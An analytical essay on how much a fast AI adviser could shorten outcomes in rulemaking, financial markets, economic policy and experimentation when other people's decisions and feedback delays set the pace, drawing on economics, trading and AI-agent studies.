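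An agency has less freedom to do what the company did. A software manager can simply decide to let a machine approve a change, but an agency needs legal authority to skip a review or a comment period. The closest official equivalent is the categorical exclusions for small energy projects, and agencies have to justify each category first. Letting machines give the approval raises further problems. People can also often spot and reverse a software failure within days, whereas a bad regulation may bind thousands of firms for years before anyone can tell what it has done.

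Staffing makes the comparison even less favourable. The software company gained reviewers, whereas by the time ProPublica described the Transportation Department's plan, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) similarly describes the Trump administration as a whole as working against itself on the government's capacity to administer. If reviewing drafts is already the bottleneck, more drafts and fewer reviewers will mean longer queues or less careful reading.

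The percentages probably don't transfer to agencies, because Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that other fields may differ. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, because agencies also draft in one place and approve in another. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises looking for where people spend too much of their time and using AI there. For an agency, that may be answering comments or chasing other offices for signatures rather than writing the first draft.

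### Better agencies or busier ones

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful about official work. He describes bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and argues that AI could improve all four. It could also make an agency's reasons easier for outsiders to examine. On this view, government is slow largely because its capacity for thinking is limited, and a fast humanlike AI would add to that capacity.

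The economist James Broughel replied in August 2026 that Caputo had described what agencies can produce but not what they want to achieve. Broughel argued that officials often settle a decision before the public process begins and then write the justification. An agency with better tools but the same incentives would therefore produce longer and more convincing justifications for the same decisions.

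Broughel's best argument is that AI may make public comments less informative to agencies. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of expert time, so an agency could assume that whoever sent it had something at stake and probably knew something useful. Similarly, in Admati and Perry's bargaining model, waiting convinces a seller only because the buyer loses something by waiting. Now that AI lets anyone write a polished comment with little effort, agencies may start to discount all of them, and people with real knowledge will then have less reason to write one.

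Agencies had trouble handling large volumes of submissions even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of American net neutrality rules were fake. Large companies had also long been able to overwhelm an agency with technical material, which made it expensive for anyone else to take part. AI lets smaller groups do the same, which is fairer in one way but gives the agency even more to read.

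Caputo accepts that agencies might appear more open without changing how they work, and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he also expects AI to change agencies' incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check their decisions directly. Officials have a good reason to get their figures right if they know that many critics can test every one overnight.

Both could be right about different offices. Caputo's answer depends on outsiders having the power to act on what they find, which a court has but a member of the public usually doesn't. Better scrutiny may also cause delay, because critics who can find every weakness in a decision will have more grounds to sue. The court stage could therefore grow longer while the drafting stage shrinks.

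The dispute matters to a principal who wants an agency to change a rule. If Broughel is right, an adviser gains little by writing a brilliant comment in the last week of the comment period. It would do better to find facts that only the principal has, such as accident records for the principal's trucks, and get them to the agency's staff before they decide.

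## Markets: fast trading, slow participants

A stock exchange can complete a trade in less than a thousandth of a second, while an agency can take four years to write a regulation. Trades are this fast because people agree to them in advance. An investor who posts an offer to sell 500 shares at $20 has already agreed to sell to anyone, so the exchange's computers only have to match the offer with a buyer. Most other things that investors, firms and customers do take weeks, months or years, so the premise that other people's moves take human time still mostly holds in financial markets.

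### Races for out-of-date prices

In latency arbitrage, the fastest traders look for prices that are briefly out of date. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When the futures price jumps, offers to sell shares in the fund at the old price remain on the exchange for an instant. The first trader to reach them buys cheaply, unless the sellers cancel them first.

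*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured these gaps between the two prices. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. A trader who needed 50 milliseconds could catch a typical gap in 2005 but would have missed it in 2011, because the profit went to whoever was fastest and other traders had become faster.

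In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied races between high-speed traders using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those from traders who lost. The average race lasted 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) and was worth about £2, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

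Faster human thought wouldn't win these races. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. At *s* = 1,000 that would be 250 microseconds, about three times as long as the average race. The winning programs follow simple rules that people wrote beforehand, so a fast adviser would be more useful for writing the rules than for making each trade.

Budish and his co-authors want exchanges to stop rewarding speed. They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival then gains only if news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the traders have to compete on price. Adopting these batch auctions would require slow decisions by exchanges and regulators. Taiwan's stock exchange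 did the reverse in 2020, replacing auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

### Five seconds without trading

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators traced this "flash crash" to a trader who used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

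At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let people enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account.

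After the pause, the E-Mini market still had far fewer waiting orders than before the crash, according to the industry association FIA. Individual shares were also running out of buyers, and some traded for a penny. Regulators soon introduced a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Pauses like these make fast thinking more valuable. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to read a screen, but at *s* = 100 it gives the adviser more than eight minutes of thought, and a five-minute halt gives it over eight hours. The adviser could use that time to work out whether a falling price reflects bad news or a faulty program, which a simple trading rule can't do.

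### The slower parts of a market

Investors can take months to move their money, even towards an obvious bargain. *Slow Moving Capital* (Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, 2007) studies three episodes in which specialised investors lost a lot of money and had to sell. Prices fell below what the assets seemed to be worth and took months to recover. Many other funds that could have bought also sold. Some may have been unable to convince their own managers that the losses were temporary, and an AI adviser that spotted the bargain sooner would still have to convince those managers.

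Firms also change their prices slowly. Nakamura and Steinsson found in *Five Facts about Prices* (2008) that only 9% to 12% of American consumer prices changed in a typical month, excluding temporary sales. At that rate, a price lasts roughly 8 to 11 months. A firm could change its prices more often without anyone's permission, though customers may resent constant changes. When a central bank changes interest rates, the effect on prices also takes many months.

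Under American law, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days. If the authorities want a closer look, the wait is much longer. According to the law firm Dechert, significant investigations took around 11 or 12 months on average in the early 2020s.

Contracts can fix terms for years. The United Auto Workers union's autumn 2023 agreements with Detroit's three big carmakers run until April 2028, about four and a half years. If an adviser found a better pay system the day after signing, the carmaker would need the union's consent to introduce it before the agreement expired.

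Customers can take even longer to adopt a new product. Tellis, Stremersch and Yin (2003), in *The International Takeoff of New Products*, found that sales in European countries took off an average of six years after a product's introduction. Entertainment products took off much sooner than kitchen and laundry appliances. AI agents that shop for people might shorten this delay, if their owners let them buy unfamiliar products.

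### An undervalued company

Suppose an adviser spends an hour reading about a company with 100 million shares priced at $20 each. It finds income that other investors have overlooked, which makes the shares worth $22. It also finds that a competitor could raise their value to $30 each by buying the company and combining the two firms' warehouses. A human team would have needed three weeks to work this out.

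The competitor, the adviser's principal, can start buying within seconds. If 20,000 shares are on offer at about $20, it can buy them all for about $400,000. When other investors notice the overlooked income and the price reaches $22, the competitor has made about $40,000.

Buying more takes time, because large orders push up the price. If a million shares change hands each day and the principal limits itself to a tenth of that, it needs 50 trading days to buy 5% of a company with 100 million shares. Above 5%, American law requires it to disclose the stake within five business days. An investor who wants to influence the company must also notify the competition authorities before its stake passes about $130 million, and then usually wait 30 days.

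The larger profit depends on a takeover. If the principal pays $26 a share and the plan works, it gains $4 on each of 100 million shares, or $400 million, which is 10,000 times what it made in the first few seconds. But the board may take two months to agree, the shareholder vote and competition review another four, and combining the warehouses and moving customers to new contracts another year. The project takes 18 months after the analysis, so saving three weeks at the start shortens it by less than 4%. A full competition investigation would make that percentage smaller.

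Finding the company first doesn't guarantee buying it, because the board can invite other bids. But a three-week head start gives the principal 15 trading days, enough to buy 1.5 million shares at the same cautious rate. If a rival then buys the company for $26 a share, the principal makes $9 million, provided its own purchases haven't raised the price. So the head start is worth far more than the first few seconds of trading but much less than a successful takeover.

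### Do trading agents gain from speed or deeper reasoning?

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of faster decisions using one day of Nvidia and Amazon share prices. In its simulation, agents that answered sooner got better prices. One language model earned 17.2% when it took 1.3 seconds per decision, and 23.1% after compressing the model cut this to 0.8 seconds. Slightly more compression raised its earnings to 26.5%, but further compression damaged its judgement until it earned nothing. A smaller model answered in about 0.4 seconds but lost money.

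The returns are unrealistic because the simulation was designed to reward speed and covered only two stocks on one day. But the result supports the idea that speed helps only when decisions remain good enough, as it did in Lin and Wang's tests. A fast humanlike AI would have an advantage here because it could answer sooner without reasoning less well.

*Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng, Granger and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents reasoned and how fast a simulated market moved. More reasoning helped agents choose which trade offers to accept, but it also took time, so they tried to accept expired offers and got stuck with unsold shares. Agents became competitive with a conventional trading program when they judged only the offers and ordinary software did the calculations and the selling. Faster thought would reduce the delays from reasoning in such a market, and might let an agent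 judge more of the trades itself.

The evidence that deeper reasoning helps is weaker when there is plenty of time. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 American shares on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked shares and bet against the ten lowest, holding both positions for five days. Increasing reasoning from none or almost none to a low setting didn't reliably raise returns in any of nine comparisons. In a repeat of the test with company names removed from the news, the extra reasoning lowered one model's returns by 0.09 percentage points a day.

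Extra reasoning may still help in investing, because share prices vary so much that the nine comparisons could easily have missed a useful gain. The amount of extra reasoning also differed greatly between models. At the low setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged fewer than 100 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per task, about a paragraph. DeepSeek-Flash is a better test because it averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning settings, but even its maximum setting didn't reliably beat no reasoning.

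Other tests suggest that general reasoning ability is a poor guide to trading profits. In *StockBench* (2025), models trained for reasoning didn't consistently outperform ordinary versions. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models trading live for six weeks in 2026, mainly in currencies. DeepSeek made more than 1,000 trades and lost 15.1%, while Qwen made between 500 and 800 and gained 9.9%. Six weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, but trading more often didn't guarantee a profit.

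Wang (2026) ran a larger test in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, with six models and 91 simulated runs covering a rising market, a falling one and a crash. No run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The agents bought shares with good news, but two models that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much. The agents decided once every five trading days and traded the next morning, by which time prices had usually reacted to the news.

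Wang also found an error that makes some trading agents look better than they are. A simple rule for trading on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. Some headlines had come out after the market closed, so nobody could have traded on them at the closing price. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

### When faster thought earns money

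Fast thinking is most useful in markets when an opportunity requires substantial analysis but disappears before people can finish it, when the principal can act without anyone else's consent, and when few rivals are equally fast. Latency arbitrage leaves too little time for analysis, and a takeover needs too many people's approval. Trading on a company's unexpected earnings report may be a better case.

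Wang measured how the share prices of ten large American companies moved in 2026 after news about earnings or forecasts. In roughly the first hour, the shares moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of the news, relative to the market. After trading costs, later movement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If a person takes two hours to analyse a report, most of this opportunity has gone by the time they finish. At *s* = 100, the same analysis takes 72 seconds.

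It is unclear whether those 72 seconds would be quick enough. Wang found no measurable profit from trading within minutes, but the detailed price data covered only 38 earnings and forecast events. Two-thirds of such headlines came out when the main market was closed, so the principal would need to trade outside normal hours.

Any advantage would also shrink as other investors bought the same adviser. If ten funds each finish the analysis in 72 seconds, they all try to buy at once, and the price rises before most of them can. A fund whose adviser runs twice as fast finishes in 36 seconds and buys first, until its rivals upgrade too. The funds would then be paying for speed mainly to avoid falling behind, as high-frequency traders did when the duration of a typical price gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7.

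## Feedback: how long it takes to learn whether a strategy worked

The feedback delay is the time before anyone can observe what a decision has done. A share trader usually finds out within days whether a purchase made money. When two governments sign a trade treaty, each learns that the other has agreed, but the treaty's effect on trade may take years to appear. The delay can be long even when a decision needs nobody else's consent. A central bank can raise interest rates in an afternoon and bond prices will move within seconds, but consumer prices may take years to respond fully.

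Feedback delay limits a fast adviser whenever the next decision depends on how the last one turned out. If a policy needs three corrections and each takes two years to show results, the corrections take at least six years, whatever the value of *s*.

### Lags in economic policy

Economists divide the delay in economic policy into a recognition lag (noticing the problem), a decision lag (agreeing what to do), an implementation lag (putting it into practice) and an effect lag (waiting for it to work). The economist Milton Friedman set out a similar list in 1948 that combined the decision and implementation lags. He thought automatic rules could remove much of the delay before a government acts, but that legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten the effect lag.

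A fast adviser would shorten the same lags as those automatic rules. It could read each new statistic on release and make a recommendation within minutes. The recognition lag could even be negative if the adviser predicted a problem well enough for the government to act in advance. Friedman considered forecasters too unreliable for this, though a better forecaster might have changed his mind.

He also suggested, as a first guess, that the tools a government can use fastest take the longest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but the effects probably take longest to appear. Public spending takes a long time to start but creates jobs almost immediately once it starts. If he was right, the adviser saves little time with either, because most of the delay in monetary policy comes after the decision, and much of the delay in public spending comes from legislation, hiring and construction.

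The effect lag is also unpredictable. Friedman and the economist Anna Schwartz later found that growth in the money supply peaked an average of 16 months before business activity did, but the gap ranged from 6 to 29 months in individual cycles. A stimulus with such a lag may start to work only after the economy has recovered by itself, and then add to the next boom.

Havránek and Rusnák's *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (2012) combined 198 estimates from 67 studies of 30 countries. After adjusting for flaws in some of the studies, it found that a rise in interest rates had its largest effect on prices after an average of 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19 months. The unadjusted averages were 42 months for the United States and 48 for the euro area, but 11 to 19 months for five newer members of the European Union.

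These averages depend on how researchers treat effects that are still growing when the study period ends. In about half the estimates, prices were still falling at the end of the period, usually five years, and Havránek and Rusnák counted the whole period as the lag. In the other half, the lag averaged 18 months.

A newer and larger review points to longer lags. *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, by Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, combined 409 studies and found that output fell most about two years after a rate rise, and prices after four to five years. *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models*, by Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025), reports similar times from European central banks' own models, about two years for output and four for prices.

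Suppose a central bank takes three months to notice a problem and decide on a response, and the response then takes 29 months to have its effect. Removing the first three months would shorten the total by 9%.

The history of monetary policy offers a rough test of whether faster thinking shortens the effect lag itself. *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* covers Britain and the United States from 1953 to 2001, when computers spread through banks and government offices. Monetary policy still took over a year to have its peak effect on inflation, and advances in information processing did not seem to have shortened the lag much.

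The lag between a change in monetary policy and its effect on inflation may not be fixed. *Have Lags in Monetary Policy Transmission Shortened?* (Doh and Foerster, 2022) found signs that it has been shorter in America since 2009, though this finding is very uncertain. By then the Federal Reserve was announcing its likely future policy, which lets people respond before interest rates change. An adviser might therefore save more time by helping a central bank explain its plans than by helping it decide sooner.

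Even after the wait, the result may be hard to interpret. Enzinger and colleagues found that researchers had favoured statistically significant results that agreed with theory, and that correcting for this cut the estimated effects by half or more. Economists needed thousands of estimates to conclude that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates probably lowers prices by no more than 0.25%. Oil prices, taxes and wages can move prices far more than that over four years, so a central bank can't tell from one decision whether it worked.

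### Reacting before the effects arrive

Engineers call the delay between an adjustment and its first visible effect "dead time". Reacting faster during dead time can make matters worse.

Suppose a shower has such a long pipe that the bather feels each turn of the tap ten seconds later. The water is at 30°C and the bather wants 38°C. A bather who turns the tap up by two degrees every five seconds until the water feels right will end up with water at 40°C. A bather who does the same every second will end up with water at 56°C, having made nine turns too many by the time it feels right.

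A bather who knows about the ten-second delay can turn the tap up eight degrees once and wait. Engineers build controllers that work this way. The best known, the Smith predictor, uses a model of the system to keep track of adjustments that haven't taken effect yet. A humanlike adviser would presumably do the same, and a fast one could run a very detailed model.

No model can remove the delay in responding to a surprise. If the hot supply suddenly weakens at the tap, the bather feels the cold ten seconds later, and the correction takes another ten seconds to arrive. A thermometer beside the tap would let the bather avoid the cold water, so detecting a problem earlier can be more useful than thinking about it faster.

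The model must also include the right delay between a decision and its effect. Some delays can be measured, but a central bank doesn't know whether its last interest rate decision will take 18 months or 48 to have its full effect. If it expects 18 and sees too little change by then, it may raise rates again when the first rise was already enough.

### Many trials in a few rounds

Waiting for results does less harm when a principal faces the same choice many times. Mathematicians call such choices "bandit" problems, after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and picks one on each turn. The gambler's regret is the total shortfall compared with playing the best machine every time.

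Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delayed results add a limited amount of regret when each machine's average payout stays the same, but multiply the regret when payouts can change in any way. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) give tighter limits in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. With stable payouts, the extra regret is roughly the largest number of results outstanding at any time, multiplied by the average gap between the best machine and the others.

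For example, suppose a shop e-mails one of several offers to one customer a day and learns 30 days later whether the customer bought anything. If the best offer earns $10 per customer and the average offer earns $8, the delay costs the shop about 30 × $2 = $60, leaving aside constant factors, which is what it would lose by choosing offers at random for the first month. The cost is the same whether the shop keeps sending offers for one year or twenty.

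With unstable payouts, the extra regret grows with the square root of the total delay. If the shop makes four times as many decisions with the same 30-day wait, this extra regret doubles. Schlisselberg and colleagues designed a method that starts by assuming stable payouts and switches to a more cautious approach if it detects signs that they are changing. It also occasionally retests rejected options in case one has become the best.

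A principal can also run many trials at once and look at the results only between batches. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyse a simple way to do this. The first batch tries every option equally often. After each batch, the method drops options that have done clearly worse than the best one, and in the last batch it uses only the option with the highest average. With *T* trials in *M* batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)). For a million trials this gives:

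| Batches | Waits for results | Size of *T* term in the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of options, so it shows only how quickly regret falls. Most of the improvement comes from the first few batches. The number of batches needed for nearly the best result grows in proportion to log₂ log₂ *T*, which is about 4.3 for a million trials and 5.3 for a trillion. In simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, Gao and colleagues found that four batches performed nearly as well as a method that used each result immediately.

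They also proved that no method can work with far fewer batches, and that choosing each batch's size after seeing earlier results barely helps. So an adviser can't replace these rounds with more analysis of the same results.

Some goals need more rounds. If one option has a clear lead, a learner with instant feedback can keep its regret very low, and a learner with batched feedback needs a number of batches proportional to log *T* to match it, where *T* is the number of trials. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that using more batches than this reduces regret by at most a constant factor. Kalkanlı and Özgür get similar performance in *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) without knowing *T* in advance. Clinical trials often have far fewer stages than log *T*, as *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes, so the limit on rounds increases their regret.

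If each result takes two years, four batches mean six years of waiting before the final choice. A principal who tried a million options one at a time would need two million years. Batching saves time because a million separate trials are available, which a fast adviser can't bring about.

The results in the table assume that the choice repeats, that each option's average payout stays the same and that one trial's result doesn't affect another's. A treaty breaks the first assumption, because the two governments negotiate it once and may not face a similar choice for decades. They also remember what happened, so a second attempt would start from a different position.

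An election meets none of the three conditions. A recession or a scandal affects voters together, so reaching a million of them doesn't amount to a million independent trials. Opponents change their tactics in response, and the next election will have different candidates. A campaign can still use batches to answer smaller questions, such as which fundraising e-mail brings in more money, by sending thousands of each version and counting the donations the next day.

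### Twelve housing policies at once

Suppose a city wants to help poor tenants keep their homes. It has twelve policy ideas, from rent subsidies to free legal advice, and will judge each by the share of tenants who still have a stable home two years later. Testing the policies one after another would take 24 years, while testing them all at once in different districts would take two.

The adviser's speed shortens the preparation. If one human team needs three months to design each policy, it needs three years for all twelve, and the project takes five years. At *s* = 100 the design work takes 11 days, so the project takes just over two years. But twelve human teams working in parallel could finish the project in two years and three months. Compared with them, the adviser saves the city less than three months and the cost of eleven extra teams.

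One district for each policy may also be too few. Suppose the best policy keeps five percentage points more tenants housed than the other eleven, which are equally good. Other differences between districts make the results vary, with a standard deviation of three points. With one district each, the best policy has only a 53% chance of coming first. With four districts each, it has a 93% chance, and the trial still takes two years. The city could then test the three policies with the best results for another two years, in 16 districts each.

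A fast adviser can choose districts that resemble one another and spot problems in the design before the trial starts, which matters when a mistake wastes two years. But it can't provide the 48 districts, and the council has to agree to treat residents of different districts differently. Some residents will object.

The districts aren't fully independent either. If a subsidy attracts tenants from the next district, rents may rise in one and fall in the other, so the same policy may work differently when applied to the whole city. The adviser could keep the districts between trial areas out of the trial, but this would leave fewer to test.

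### Earlier measures and their mistakes

The city could shorten the wait by finding a proxy, an early measurement that predicts the two-year result. The number of eviction cases filed in the first six months is an obvious candidate. If it predicted the result well, the city could run four rounds of trials in the time it now needs for one.

A proxy works only if it reflects the policy's effect on the final result. For example, one of the twelve policies might make landlords wait six months before filing an eviction case. Filings would then fall to almost nothing in the first six months, but the policy might not prevent any evictions in the end.

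Combining several early measures can sometimes make a long wait unnecessary. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and two other economists tested this on a job-training programme in California. They found that employment figures from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

Researchers at Netflix tested how well 14 days of data from 200 experiments predicted the results after 63 days. The early and later conclusions matched about 95% of the time, but the early predictions missed at least a fifth of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. The conditions were favourable for a proxy, because the researchers were predicting the same measure only seven weeks ahead.

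Proxies have been less reliable in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. In a large trial of two of these drugs, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. Between 2008 and 2012, American regulators granted 36 cancer-drug approvals based on early measures such as tumour shrinkage. By 2015, trials had shown longer survival for 5 of them and no improvement in survival for 18, while the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13.

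A fast adviser could search decades of housing records for early measures that predicted the final result. But it could make a weak proxy more misleading. If it drafts thousands of policies and recommends whichever it expects to do best on six-month filings, it is likely to favour policies like the compulsory wait, which lower filings without keeping people housed. The city therefore has to keep measuring the two-year result. When a policy is of an unfamiliar kind, the city won't know how far to trust the proxy until the first two years are over.

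### Blaming the wrong adviser

When a result arrives, the principal still has to work out which advice caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a small version of this problem with a naval computer game. Players had five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many would attack the enemy's carrier and how many would defend their own. One AI adviser advised on attack and another on defence. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

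Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Players who kept the same approach to defence often switched to a later attack after a bad game, but did so much less often after a good one. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players were correcting the wrong decision and blaming the wrong adviser.

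The experiment doesn't show that delay caused the mistake, because it had no group with immediate feedback and players could see a running score during each game. Parakh and Feigh also inferred what players blamed from their actions, without analysing the players' own explanations. The delays lasted minutes, and a principal looking back over two years would have many more decisions to blame, so the mistake could well be more common.

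A principal can reduce the risk of blaming the wrong plan by asking each adviser to write down in advance what should happen and when. For example, a negotiation adviser might expect a counteroffer by March, and a publicity adviser might expect public support to reach 50% by May. If the counteroffer comes on time but support is still at 40% in June, the principal has a reason to question the publicity plan first.

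## What extra thought buys while others decide

At *s* = 100, an 11-day wait gives a fast adviser about three years to think. If the fourth premise is right that nothing substitutes for other people's moves, most of that time is useless. But the extra thinking could save rounds by making the next move much better, or by letting the adviser predict replies instead of waiting for them.

### Thinking time in chess and Go

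Game programs give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can change a program's thinking time and keep everything else the same. They usually measure how many Elo points a program gains when its thinking time doubles. A 100-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 64%. A hundredfold speed-up is about 6.6 doublings.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that Go programs seem to gain a steady number of points with each doubling of thinking time, but that people probably don't. A person who spends a hundred times as long on a move gets tired and runs out of ideas. A fast humanlike AI might avoid the tiredness but still run out of ideas.

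Programs can also get diminishing returns from more thinking time. Fog of War chess is closer to strategy than Go is, because each player sees only the squares that their own pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe Obscuro, a program that beat the world's top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. They also played two versions of Obscuro against each other, giving one twice as long to think. At a small fraction of a second per move, the version with more time scored between 56% and 57%, an advantage of about 46 rating points. By 16 seconds per move, another doubling added only 16 points.

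All eight doublings together, which gave 256 times as much thought, added about 239 points, almost exactly Obscuro's lead over the human champion. If each further doubling added 16 points, the next hundredfold increase would add about 106, enough to score 65% against the version without the increase.

Obscuro gained slightly more from good judgement than from thinking 256 times as long. It normally evaluates positions with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Zhang and Sandholm played it against a version that used a crude count of pieces and visible squares instead, and the normal version scored 81.9%, a lead of about 262 Elo points. A fast humanlike adviser gets the extra time to think but is limited to human judgement.

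Politics is also harder to search than any form of chess. A chess program can list every legal move and simulate its result without error. Obscuro can even keep a complete list of the positions that fit its observations, usually no more than a million. A diplomat can't list everything that another cabinet might want, or be sure that its finance minister will still be in office next month. Searching further then means working out more consequences of assumptions that may be wrong.

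Unlike chess players, negotiators can sometimes find a deal that helps both sides, and a long search may turn up one that neither had considered.

### Longer reasoning in negotiation and forecasting

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested the effect of longer reasoning directly. They ran 720 negotiations between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. In each, a buyer who knew how strong demand was bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high effort, with most of the fall between low and medium. Any changes in the total value of the deals, or in how the two sides divided it, were small enough to be due to chance.

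Agents given extra thought needed 14% fewer bargaining rounds. The same reduction would save about 16 days in a ten-round negotiation with 11-day waits, nearly six times what an adviser saves by going from ten times human speed to a hundred times. This is the best evidence so far that extra thought can replace some waiting, although the agents were bargaining over a simple contract whose rules they knew.

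Both sides reasoned for longer, so the test can't show what one side gains by out-thinking the other. Another comparison suggests the gain may be small. When Liang and Xu replaced the GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the same seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Patience mattered more than cleverness, as in Rubinstein's model. Across the main experiments, the level of patience assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced.

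A competition led by researchers at MIT offers some evidence that long preparation helps. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning varied only through the instructions. The best all-round entry told its agent to prepare at length before bargaining by ranking its goals, valuing each item, setting a walk-away price, considering what the other side wanted and comparing several strategies.

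This agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied. But its instructions also stopped counterparts from extracting its plans, so preparation may not fully explain these results. The agent that kept the most value used a simpler method, tricking other agents into revealing their positions, and its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%.

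Talking to other players may reduce a strong reasoner's advantage. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with Kimi-K2. o3 led by 3.1 points when players couldn't talk and by 0.65 when they could, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Promises to other players may have restricted o3's moves. The two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so this is only weak evidence.

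Fresh news can improve forecasts more than extra thought. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, with news arriving one simulated day at a time and no answer options supplied. The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, got 25% right, though newer models have since overtaken GPT 5.5. More reasoning effort helped up to the second-highest setting, but the highest setting added nothing. Cutting off the daily news lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 17.9%.

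An adviser that stays connected during an 11-day wait benefits from the news that arrives in that time, but an adviser running at human speed would get the same news.

Sometimes more reasoning also does harm, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

AI models are good at predicting how large groups of people will react on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. But simulated answers can look convincing without being right, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects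 in social science experiments* (2026) warns.

Newer models can also forecast the size of effects in real economic trials. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error across 862 results was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

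Most effects in such trials are small, so even a forecaster who always predicts no effect will often be close. Astra's average squared error was a little over half of that forecaster's. A few papers with surprising results accounted for much of the remaining error. The models gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted badly, so an adviser could act on the narrow forecasts and run trials for the rest.

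Forecasts like these could save a principal considerable time. The city with twelve housing policies could drop the least promising ones before its two-year trial and test each of the others in more districts. It would still need the trial, because the forecasts tend to miss surprises, such as a policy that works unusually well.

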